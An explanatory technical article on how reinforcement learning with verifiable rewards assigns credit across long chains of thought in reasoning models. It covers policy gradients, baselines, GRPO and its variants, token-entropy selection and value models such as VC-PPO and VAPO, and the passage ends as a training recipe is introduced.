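# How reinforcement learning assigns credit across long chains of thought, and whether the resulting reasoning carries beyond checkable tasks

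## How a reasoning model learns from one grade per answer

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program grades the final answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The reasoning can run to tens of thousands of words, but the model receives only one grade, at the end. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of the reasoning deserve the reward or the blame. Programs can grade mathematics and code but not most of what people ask of a model, so it also matters whether reasoning learned from these grades helps with other tasks.

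### The terms, through one problem

Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the multiples of 3 between 1 and 100, which is 1,683. It writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The policy is the model seen as this rule for choosing the next token. The full reply, including the chain of thought and the final answer, is a trace, and a trace sampled during training is a rollout. Because the draws are random, several rollouts of the same prompt will usually differ, and some will end in 1,683 while others end in something else.

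A checker compares the final answer with the stored one and returns an outcome reward, here 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A task is verifiable if a program can check its result. Mathematics and code with tests qualify, and Kyars's *What is RLVR* also includes formal proofs and some work with tools. Plain RLVR ignores how the model reached the answer, so a trace that arrives at 1,683 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a flawless one.

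Two releases established the method. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented the o1 model and reported that accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The post left out the algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions and learned from only two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for following the required format for the reasoning and answer. With 16 rollouts per question and 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million rollouts in all, its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer although no reward favoured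 length, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became common as the model began to go back over its own work. Training runs have since grown much larger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI laboratory Reflection, reports over 100 million rollouts in four weeks.

### How long the traces are

The longer the trace, the more tokens share one grade. A school-level word problem takes about 500 tokens, according to Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit-assignment methods. Competition problems take far more. On AIME 2025 the original DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12,000 tokens per question, and the updated version of May 2025, R1-0528, averaged 23,000, as VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* reported from DeepSeek's own model card. (The larger figure often appears under the name of R1 without the distinction.)

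Small models now write at similar length. *Budget Internalization*, a paper of November 2026, tested Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on AIME problems before any further training. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the model used about 27,000 on average and got 78% of the problems right. With a limit of 8,000, it got 8% right, so most of that length helped it reach correct answers.

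During training, developers cap how many tokens a model can write in each answer. R1-Zero's cap was 32,768 tokens, later raised to 65,536. *UloRL* (2025) used a cap of 128,000, as did the MiniCPM RL Team in 2026 for JustRL II, a training recipe for small models. In the team's comparison run, the mean answer length stayed near 30,000 tokens for the first hundred updates and then climbed to about 50,000. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports similar lengths under a cap of 81,920, with a median of about 17,600 tokens in the first stage of reinforcement learning and lengths around 50,000 in the next.

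Credit is harder to assign for agents, which are models that act through tools over many turns, because their traces are longer and a right-or-wrong grade still carries at most one bit of information. Zhang puts their traces at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents on traces with more than 75 turns of tool use.

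### From a grade to an update

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, meaning the average over prompts and over the traces that the policy would write for them. Call the model's adjustable numbers, its weights, $\theta$. Write $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that the policy gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. The direction in which to move the weights is the policy gradient:

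$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $R$ the reward of a trace and $T$ its number of tokens. For each token in a trace, the algorithm computes the change to the weights that would make that token more likely at its position. It adds up these changes over the trace, multiplies the sum by the reward, and averages the results over many traces.

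The formula follows in two steps. First, the expected reward is the sum over all possible traces of probability times reward, so its gradient is the sum of each reward times the gradient of that trace's probability. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the sum back into an average that sampling can estimate. Second, the probability of a trace is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The reward is only a multiplier in the formula, so the checker can be any program that returns a number, regardless of how it computes that number.

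Estimating the average from single rollouts in this way is the REINFORCE method, which dates from 1992. With rewards of 0 and 1, the unmodified method pushes up the probability of every token in a successful trace, while a failed trace has no effect because its update is multiplied by zero. On a problem that the model nearly always solves, almost every rollout therefore makes its own tokens more likely, whether or not they helped.

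### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

The remedy is to subtract the expected reward, called the baseline $b$, from the actual reward $R$. The difference, $R - b$, is the advantage. With a baseline of 0.9, a success counts for +0.1 and a failure for −0.9, so each rare failure has nine times the weight of a success.

It may look as if this changes what the model learns, since every reward has shifted. On average it does not. *KL for a KL* (2026) sets out the argument token by token. Let $c$ stand for the prompt and everything written so far, and $v$ for a possible next token. The baseline adds to the expected update, apart from its sign, the amount

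$$b(c) \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid c)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid c) = b(c)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid c) = b(c)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so one token's probability can rise only if others fall. Pushing every token up in proportion to its probability therefore has no net effect.

The baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose the policy chooses between tokens A and B with equal probability, and a single weight sets the log-odds of A. The gradient of the sampled token's log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A leads to a correct answer 95% of the time and B 85%, the true gradient is 0.025, a slight preference for A, with or without a baseline. The variance of an estimate from one rollout is 0.224 without a baseline and 0.022 with a baseline of 0.9, so reaching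 the same precision without the baseline would take about ten times as many rollouts.

The proof's one condition is that the baseline must not depend on the token being judged or on anything after it, though it may depend on the prompt and the text already written. In the extreme case, using a rollout's own reward as its baseline would make every advantage zero and stop learning. Milder violations bias the gradient, and according to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) they can lead the policy to settle on a worse solution. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) describes a common safeguard, which is to use the average reward of the other rollouts of the same prompt as the baseline. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, instead uses the mean of the whole group, including the rollout being scored.

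### A trace with a mistake and a repair

A baseline may depend on the text so far, so it can differ from one point of the trace to the next. The natural choice at each point is the value, which is the average reward the policy would get if it continued from there. With rewards of 0 and 1, the value is the chance of success. The following trace for the problem above has four steps and ends with the correct answer. The chances of success are invented, and the starting value is 0.5.

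| Step | What the model writes | Value after the step | Ideal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the multiples: 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 99 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Counts them as 32, which is wrong | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 3 | Divides 99 by 3, gets 33 and corrects the count | 0.6 | +0.5 |
| 4 | Multiplies 33 by the average, 51, and answers 1,683 | 1.0 | +0.4 |

The ideal credit for a step is its advantage, the change in value that the step causes. Step 1 is routine and leaves the chance of success unchanged. Step 2 is a mistake from which this policy seldom recovers, and step 3 repairs it. The credits sum to +0.5, the amount by which the final reward of 1 exceeds the starting value of 0.5. In any trace, the credits sum to the final reward minus the starting value, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

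These numbers depend on the current policy as well as the text, so they can't be measured once and stored. If the model later learns to check its counts habitually, the same slip in step 2 might lower the value by just 0.05, to 0.45.

### How a reward spreads

In training, nobody knows the values in the table. The algorithm receives a reward of 1 at the end, and this reward affects other tokens, traces and prompts in three ways that are easy to confuse.

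The policy-gradient formula sums over all the tokens of a trace. With a single baseline per prompt, every token receives the same advantage, which the MiniCPM RL Team describes as "broadcast unchanged to every token". In the example, all four steps get +0.5, including the miscount, so the update makes the miscount more likely.

The error averages out over many rollouts. Of the traces that miscount at step 2, one in ten ends correctly and receives +0.5, and nine in ten fail and receive −0.5. The average is −0.4, exactly the ideal credit. Grading whole traces therefore points the right way in expectation but is imprecise for any one trace. This is a serious problem when traces are long and each rollout takes a lot of compute. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) identifies the thousands of token choices that precede any reward as an obstacle to credit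 assignment. Zhang calls the uniform advantage crude but workable for shorter traces and increasingly uninformative for agents, where one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it.

Training can also assign credit with a value model, a second network that learns to predict the value at every token. The outcome of one trace corrects the predictions along it, and those predictions then help to score other traces that pass through similar points. If the value model has been trained on enough traces where a miscount led to a wrong answer, it will predict something near 0.1 after step 2, and the miscount will be penalized even in a trace that reaches the right answer. If it still predicts 0.5 there, the miscount receives no penalty and the repair receives a credit of 0.1 instead of 0.5. The accuracy of the credit therefore depends on the accuracy of the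 predictions, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes learning them from final outcomes alone as inherently difficult.

The remaining route is through the weights, which are shared across all prompts. An update that makes "divide 99 by 3 to check the count" more likely here will also change what the model writes about other sums, and perhaps about subjects unrelated to arithmetic. No setting in the algorithm determines how far this effect spreads. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025; *Nature* version) gives an early indication by comparing the model before and after a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 59% to 74%. On two benchmarks of how well people would like the model's replies to general requests, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

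## Grading whole answers against each other

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the mean reward of several rollouts of one prompt as its baseline, so it needs no value model. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024, the year before R1, and several successors change only one or two terms in its formula.

### One group in numbers

If two of eight rollouts of a prompt are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. GRPO then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, which gives +1.73 and −0.58.

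Including the rollout's own reward in the mean breaks the rule for unbiased baselines. The usual safeguard, the leave-one-out baseline, averages only the other seven rewards. For a correct rollout these average 1/7 and the advantage is +0.857. For a wrong one they average 2/7 and the advantage is −0.286. Both figures are 8/7 of the GRPO advantages before the division, and the same holds for any group. If $G$ is the number of rollouts, $R_i$ the reward of one of them, $b_i$ the average of the others and $\mu$ the mean of all, then

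$$R_i - \mu = R_i - \frac{R_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *LE CRITIQUE* that the breach does little harm, because it only makes every update slightly smaller by a constant factor.

If the trace with the miscount and the repair is one of the two correct rollouts, all four of its steps get +1.73, including the miscount. Every token in the six wrong rollouts gets −0.58, even where the model lists the multiples of 3 correctly.

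For one prompt, GRPO maximises the average of the following quantity over the $G$ rollouts:

$$\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t\le T_i}\min\Big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$ and $T_i$ its number of tokens. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is needed because developers usually make several updates from one large batch of rollouts. From the second update on, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the traces, and $r_{i,t}$ compares a token's current probability with its probability at the time of writing. Once the ratio has moved past a limit in the direction of the advantage, often by 20%, the token drops out of the update. This clipping comes from PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm that uses a value model. The original GRPO also has a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which many later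 recipes omit.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The division changes how much each prompt counts, because the standard deviation is small when nearly all rollouts agree.

| Correct out of 8 | Advantages without the division (correct, wrong) | With the division (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875, −0.125 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 |
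| 7 | +0.125, −0.875 | +0.38, −2.65 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias because it gives more weight to questions that are too easy or too hard. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes the division. The table shows that very easy and very hard prompts produce larger advantages than evenly split ones, but only for the rollouts in the minority. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, makes the same claim without this restriction.

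Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the effect on the whole update. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, and let $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ be the standard deviation. Each correct rollout has the advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each wrong one $-k/(G\sigma)$. Leaving aside clipping and the division by length, the update for the prompt is

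$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,(u-w)=\sigma\,(u-w)$$

Here $u$ is the average direction that makes the correct rollouts more likely, and $w$ is the same for the wrong ones. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. An evenly split group has the largest factor under both rules, and the division only narrows the gap between it and other groups. A group with one correct rollout has 66% of an even split's factor with the division and 44% without it.

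With very large groups, leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation amounts to maximising the average success rate $p$. Keeping it amounts to maximising the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which rises steeply near 0 and 1. A small gain on a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time then counts about 2.3 times as much as the same gain on a prompt that it solves half the time. Bay and Yearick applied these formulas to the success rates of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection. Problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time accounted for 14% of the total gradient without the division and 25% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14% and 17%.

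Extra weight on hard problems may also be useful. In the same simulation, GRPO raised the hardest quarter of problems to a 99% success rate, compared with 88% for the version without the division. But each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so learning one problem could not help or hurt another, and the result is weak evidence about real language models.

### Dividing by length

GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, the factor $1/T_i$ in the formula. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 and 1,000 tokens receives a push of −0.00058 per token. A wrong answer with the same advantage and 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of that. Longer wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token, while shorter correct answers are reinforced more per token.

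Answers grew longer during R1-Zero's training, which many readers took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's division by answer length may have caused part of this growth. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead. Answers grew longer in both runs as the reward rose, and with GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off. Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong answers on test problems while maintaining accuracy. The same flaw appeared in all five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues checked, which divided by length although PPO's published formula does not.

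*DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the group. Every token in a group then has the same weight, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens has ten times the total influence of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens.

### Groups with identical grades

If all rollouts of a prompt get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the update. For a success rate $p$, this happens with probability

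$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts and a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups carry no signal. With a success rate of 5%, about 66% carry none, almost always because all eight answers are wrong. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick put the average at 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64. In 64 attempts per problem, Llama-3.1-8B failed every time on 4% of the problems and succeeded every time on another 7%, so groups of up to 64 would have carried no signal on those problems. The share of zero-signal groups also changes during training as the model learns to solve more of the prompts.

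DAPO discards these groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes the purpose as keeping training stable, since the number of prompts contributing to each update would otherwise vary. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions that this requires extra sampling. For prompts with a 5% success rate, the policy must generate about 24 rollouts to get one usable group of eight.

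DAPO also lowers the reward of overlong answers and raises the upper clipping limit, typically from 20% to 28%. The higher limit matters most for unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 1% can now rise to 1.28% instead of 1.2% before clipping stops it. A token at 90% could never reach even the old limit, which would be 108%.

### How much information one grade holds

A grade holds less than its maximum of one bit when the result is predictable. The exact amount for a success rate $p$ is the entropy

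$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.29 bits at 5%. Eight independent grades at 5% hold 2.3 bits in total. If each rollout has 30,000 tokens, about the mean early in the JustRL II run, those 2.3 bits have to guide the update of 240,000 tokens. Naming a single faulty token among 30,000 would by itself take about 15 bits.

The grade sets only the sign and size of the update, while the direction comes from text the policy wrote itself, most of which is already sensible. Although all the tokens in a trace have the same advantage, the update can still separate useful tokens from useless ones, partly because rollouts of the same prompt overlap.

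### Credit from shared openings

This example uses the earlier group, with two correct rollouts out of eight, but leaves out the division by the standard deviation. All eight rollouts begin with the same list of multiples. Five then make the same miscount, and one of those five corrects it and reaches the right answer. The other three count correctly, but only one of them reaches the right answer.

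The eight pushes on the opening list add up to 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0, which is the ideal credit for a routine step. The pushes on the miscount add up to 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25, so the update makes the miscount less likely even though one trace containing it was rewarded. The correct count gets a total of +0.25, and the repair, which occurs only in a successful trace, gets +0.75.

Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that this holds in general. When several rollouts share an opening, GRPO makes the same update as an algorithm that gives the shared tokens a process reward (a score for an intermediate step) equal to those rollouts' average reward, then subtracts the group mean. For the miscount, the average is 0.2, and subtracting the group mean leaves −0.05 per rollout, or −0.25 across the five. The proof assumes that every token has equal weight,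 as in DAPO, and that the algorithm makes only one update per batch.

This implicit credit is cruder than the ideal credit for a step, because it compares the expected reward after the step with that at the start of the trace, not just before the step. A routine sentence that follows an uncorrected miscount is therefore penalized too. The method also depends on rollouts that match word for word. Sullivan and Koller trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and found some shared opening in 99.8% of the groups of six and in every group of 36, but a shared opening may be just a few words. Overlap increased as the model became more predictable, but these answers had at most 4,096 tokens. If two rollouts diverge early and run for 30,000 tokens, their shared opening is a tiny part of each.

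Sullivan and Koller also see a defect in how GRPO adds up the pushes. If three rollouts share an opening and only one succeeds, the opening may be pushed down three times, which makes the successful continuation harder to reach. Their modified version divides the push on each token by the number of rollouts that share it. It beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, with two models of about a billion parameters. The drawback, in principle, is that it gives rare continuations more weight than their probability warrants, whereas counting each rollout once keeps the group an unbiased sample of the policy.

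### The cancellation hypothesis

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation that does not require rollouts to have identical openings. Cheng and colleagues recorded the log-probability of every token in a batch of rollouts before and after a single GRPO update. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their advantage, becoming less likely in correct rollouts or more likely in wrong ones, and the proportions of rising and falling tokens were almost the same in both groups. Some of these shifts may be trivial, because any change above one millionth counted as a movement. But the pattern largely disappeared when they trained on the correct rollouts alone, which suggests that correct and wrong rollouts affect each other's tokens.

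They can do so because all tokens share the same weights. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $j$, $N$ the number of tokens in the batch and $\eta$ the size of the update. To first order, meaning for a very small update, the log-probability of token $j$ changes by

$$\Delta_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\left(A_j\,\lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k\neq j} A_k\; g_j\cdot g_k\right)$$

The first term is the effect of the token's own advantage. The second is the sum of the side effects from updates to all other tokens. If the second term is larger in magnitude and has the opposite sign, the token's probability moves in the opposite direction to its advantage.

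The side effect of token $k$ on token $j$ depends on how well their gradients align. To find out when they do, Cheng and colleagues considered only the last layer of the network, which turns an internal vector $h$ into a score for each token in the vocabulary. For that layer

$$g_j\cdot g_k = (h_j\cdot h_k)\;\,(e_j-\pi_j)\cdot(e_k-\pi_k)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the list of probabilities at position $j$, and $e_j$ is a list with 1 for the token that the model wrote and 0 for all others. If the model wrote the same token $v$ in both places, the last product is roughly

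$$\big(1-\pi_j(v)\big)\big(1-\pi_k(v)\big)$$

The exact expression has one more term, for the overlap between the two lists on other tokens, which is never negative. If the token had a probability of 30% in both places, the product is 0.49, and if it had 99%, the product is 0.0001. For two different tokens, the value is usually close to zero. Coupling is therefore strong mainly between occurrences of the same token that the model was unsure about.

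Under the cancellation hypothesis, an uncertain word that occurs equally often in correct and wrong rollouts receives upward and downward pushes that roughly cancel, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. A word that is more frequent in the correct rollouts gets a net upward push. In the running example, "check" could gain from appearing more often in correct rollouts even if no two rollouts used it after the same text.

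To test the coupling, the researchers removed selected tokens from the update and measured how this changed the probability of a target token. Removing uncertain occurrences of the same token made the target less likely in 75% of cases, so those occurrences would have boosted it. Removing random tokens lowered its probability in 50% of cases, as expected by chance. When the removed tokens met only one of the two conditions, the rate was 66% for the same token and 43% for low confidence. The researchers used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual optimiser, because Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient and would have hidden differences in size. The test therefore confirms the mechanism under simplified conditions. The last-layer formula is also only a rough guide to the whole network, since updating that layer alone moved tokens in the same direction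 as a full update about 70% of the time.

Coupling would help only if the tokens that gain from it are the useful ones. Cheng and colleagues used the same saved model and batch of rollouts to compare a normal GRPO update with an update on the correct rollouts only. The correct-only update mostly raised the probability of formatting and template tokens, which appear in nearly all answers. The normal update shifted the gains towards nouns, verbs and connecting words.

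They also estimated the value of individual tokens. For each sampled token, the model wrote 256 continuations from just before it and 256 from just after it. The token's value was the difference in success rate between the two sets, corrected for how often the model would have chosen that token anyway. In both correct and wrong rollouts, tokens that the update had made more likely had a higher value on average than those it had made less likely. The gap widened with more prompts per batch and more rollouts per prompt, as expected if it comes from comparing rollouts, but in those experiments it was measured in thousandths. This hidden credit is better than chance on average, but it can still be wrong about many single tokens.

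Common training software can disturb the cancellation, because it splits a large batch at random and may place the rollouts of one prompt in different updates. Cheng and colleagues tried keeping each prompt's rollouts together, and also tried delaying each update until correct and wrong rollouts were both well represented. The following are average scores in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks.

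| Model | Standard GRPO | Prompts kept together | Balanced rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

Putting correct and wrong rollouts into separate updates, which prevents cancellation, made the results much worse. These findings fit the hypothesis, but the gains have other possible explanations. The standard run with the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed during training, so the seven-point gain over it comes partly from avoiding that collapse. The gain for the 4-billion-parameter model was under two points. The standard runs also lacked DAPO's filter for zero-signal groups, and balancing the rewards may supply some of the same benefit. All the experiments used mathematics problems and answers of at most 8,192 tokens.

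### Where the updates matter most

The coupling formula also implies that a token whose probability was already close to 1 hardly responds to its own advantage, since $(1-\pi_j(v))^2$ is then close to zero. Most tokens are like this. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of the policy's choice at more than a million positions in answers to AIME problems. The entropy, which is zero if one token is certain and high if many are about equally likely, was below 0.01 at half of the positions. The positions with the highest entropy often held words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go in several directions, while word endings and fragments of formulas had the lowest entropy.

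The team then trained models with DAPO but applied the update only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 averaged 70.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.6% when trained on all tokens. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 64.4% compared with 61.4%, and the 8-billion-parameter version 54.2% compared with 53.7%. Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. These Qwen models, at least, evidently learn mostly from the high-entropy tokens. A trial with Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, but Wang and colleagues considered it less convincing because both versions scored low.

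Training on fewer tokens also made the answers longer, by about 1,400 tokens on average for the largest model, which may explain some of the improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on fewer tokens helps by keeping the policy exploring more varied solutions.

High entropy shows where the policy had a real choice, but not whether it chose well. If a trace reaches the right answer despite a miscount, this method still rewards every uncertain token, including any that led to the miscount. Entropy is also an imperfect guide to which tokens matter. When Cheng and colleagues compared the values of rising and falling tokens, the gap was widest among the top 40% of tokens by entropy and smaller among the most uncertain tokens alone.

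The finding makes the scarcity of information less puzzling, because training has far fewer decisions to adjust than there are tokens. Training also leaves most of the original model's pattern of high-entropy positions in place. After 1,360 updates of the 14-billion-parameter model, 87% of the positions with the highest entropy were the same as before training.

### Large models trained without a value model

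Group comparison is still used at the largest scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for different domains, using GRPO with settings close to those of its earlier models. It then combined them by on-policy distillation, in which one model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities the specialists assign to the tokens in them. Distillation replaced the final stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks used for the previous version.

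*Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) trains a model for business use with a modified DAPO. It adopts the rule of training on the 20% most uncertain tokens, in this case because DAPO became unstable on large models that activate only some of their parameters for each token. It also changes how DAPO replaces zero-signal groups, and reports a 53% gain in training efficiency over the original procedure.

These choices show that whole-answer grades can train very capable models, but they leave open whether finer credit would do better. Simplicity is a strong reason to prefer GRPO, since a value model is another large network to train and run. But Venkatraman and colleagues list drawbacks of using groups: the slowest rollout holds up the rest of its group, and all tokens in a rollout still share one advantage. A value model can avoid both problems if its predictions are accurate enough.

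## Training a value model to score every point of a trace

A value model supplies a separate baseline at each token of a single rollout, so it doesn't need a group of rollouts. It is usually a copy of the policy with a new output layer, the value head, which turns the network's internal vector at each token into one number, the predicted final reward. PPO has always used a value model. Many developers of reasoning models dropped the value model because it predicted rewards poorly on long traces, but since 2025 several teams have found causes of the problem and ways to fix it.

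### How a value model learns

The training data are rollouts with their final rewards. Training reduces the squared error between the reward and the prediction at every position:

$$L(\phi)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\big(V_\phi(c_t)-R\big)^2$$

where $V_\phi$ is the value model with weights $\phi$, $c_t$ is the prompt with the text before token $t$, and $R$ is the final reward.

This target is crude for any single trace, since it is either 0 or 1. But the squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome, so with enough traces the predictions approach the true chances of success. The network can also apply what it has learned to miscounts in other problems, whereas a group mean reflects only the rollouts of one prompt.

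Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* that the value model must learn both which answers count as correct and how the policy is likely to continue from a given point, using only final rewards.

There are two basic ways to turn the predictions into advantages. One subtracts the value before a token from the final reward, and the other subtracts it from the value after the token. The advantages below are for the trace with the miscount and the repair, assuming that each step is one token and the predictions are perfect.

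| Step | Value before | Value after | Final reward minus value before | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the multiples | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2. Miscounts them | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| 3. Corrects the count | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| 4. Finds the answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Subtracting the value from the final reward still rewards the miscount in this trace, and penalizes it only on average over many traces. The subtraction helps by reducing noise. In a trace that never recovers from the miscount, the miscount gets −0.5 and the next step only −0.1, because failure was already expected by then. Using the change in value instead penalizes the miscount immediately, but any error in the predicted values directly affects the update. Most systems blend the two methods through a setting called lambda, which is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

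Developers judge a value model by its explained variance, $1-\mathrm{Var}(R-V)/\mathrm{Var}(R)$. Perfect predictions score 1 and a constant guess scores 0. A negative score means that subtracting the predictions makes the signal noisier than subtracting a constant would.

### Why answers collapsed in early attempts

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with ordinary PPO. Soon after training began, its answers became much shorter and its accuracy on AIME fell. Length did not affect the checker's score, so the cause had to be in the advantages, which the team found were systematically higher for earlier tokens.

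The error arose because the team had followed common practice and started the value model as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score complete replies. Both output a single number, but a reward model learns only from the score at the last token and tends to give unfinished text a low score. When it is used as a value model, its predictions rise along the trace simply because the text is becoming more complete, and the algorithm treats every rise as progress.

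With lambda at its usual 0.95, a token's advantage is a weighted sum of the value changes from that token onwards, with weights of 1, 0.95, 0.95² and so on. If the predicted value rises by 0.001 per token, every token far from the end gets an undeserved bonus of about 0.02. Tokens near the end get a smaller bonus because fewer rises follow them. Yuan and colleagues concluded that this bias towards early tokens shortened the answers.

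Their method, VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO), first trains the value model alone, on rollouts from the fixed starting policy. With this value pretraining, answer length no longer collapsed. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The team attributes the drop at 150 steps to overfitting. VC-PPO also trains the value model on the full final reward, because with a lambda of 0.95 the reward fades almost to nothing before it reaches the early tokens.

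With a context limit of 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. At 16,000 tokens, GRPO scored 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%. VC-PPO beat GRPO only in mathematics, the subject of most of the training problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GRPO scored 49.4% and VC-PPO 48.8%.

A month later, many of the same ByteDance researchers published a fuller method, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). It started from the same Qwen model and reached 60.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for DAPO. Three repeated runs all peaked between 60% and 61%. Without value pretraining, the score fell to 11%.

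VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO comes partly from training the policy to imitate its own correct answers. Without this imitation, VAPO scored 54%. VAPO otherwise shares several of DAPO's features, including the higher clipping limit and equal weight for every token, so about four points of the lead may come from the value model and the way VAPO uses it.

### The training recipe

Two methods refine this approach. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, which uses one rollout per prompt. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a recipe that works with groups or single rollouts. Together they give the following procedure.

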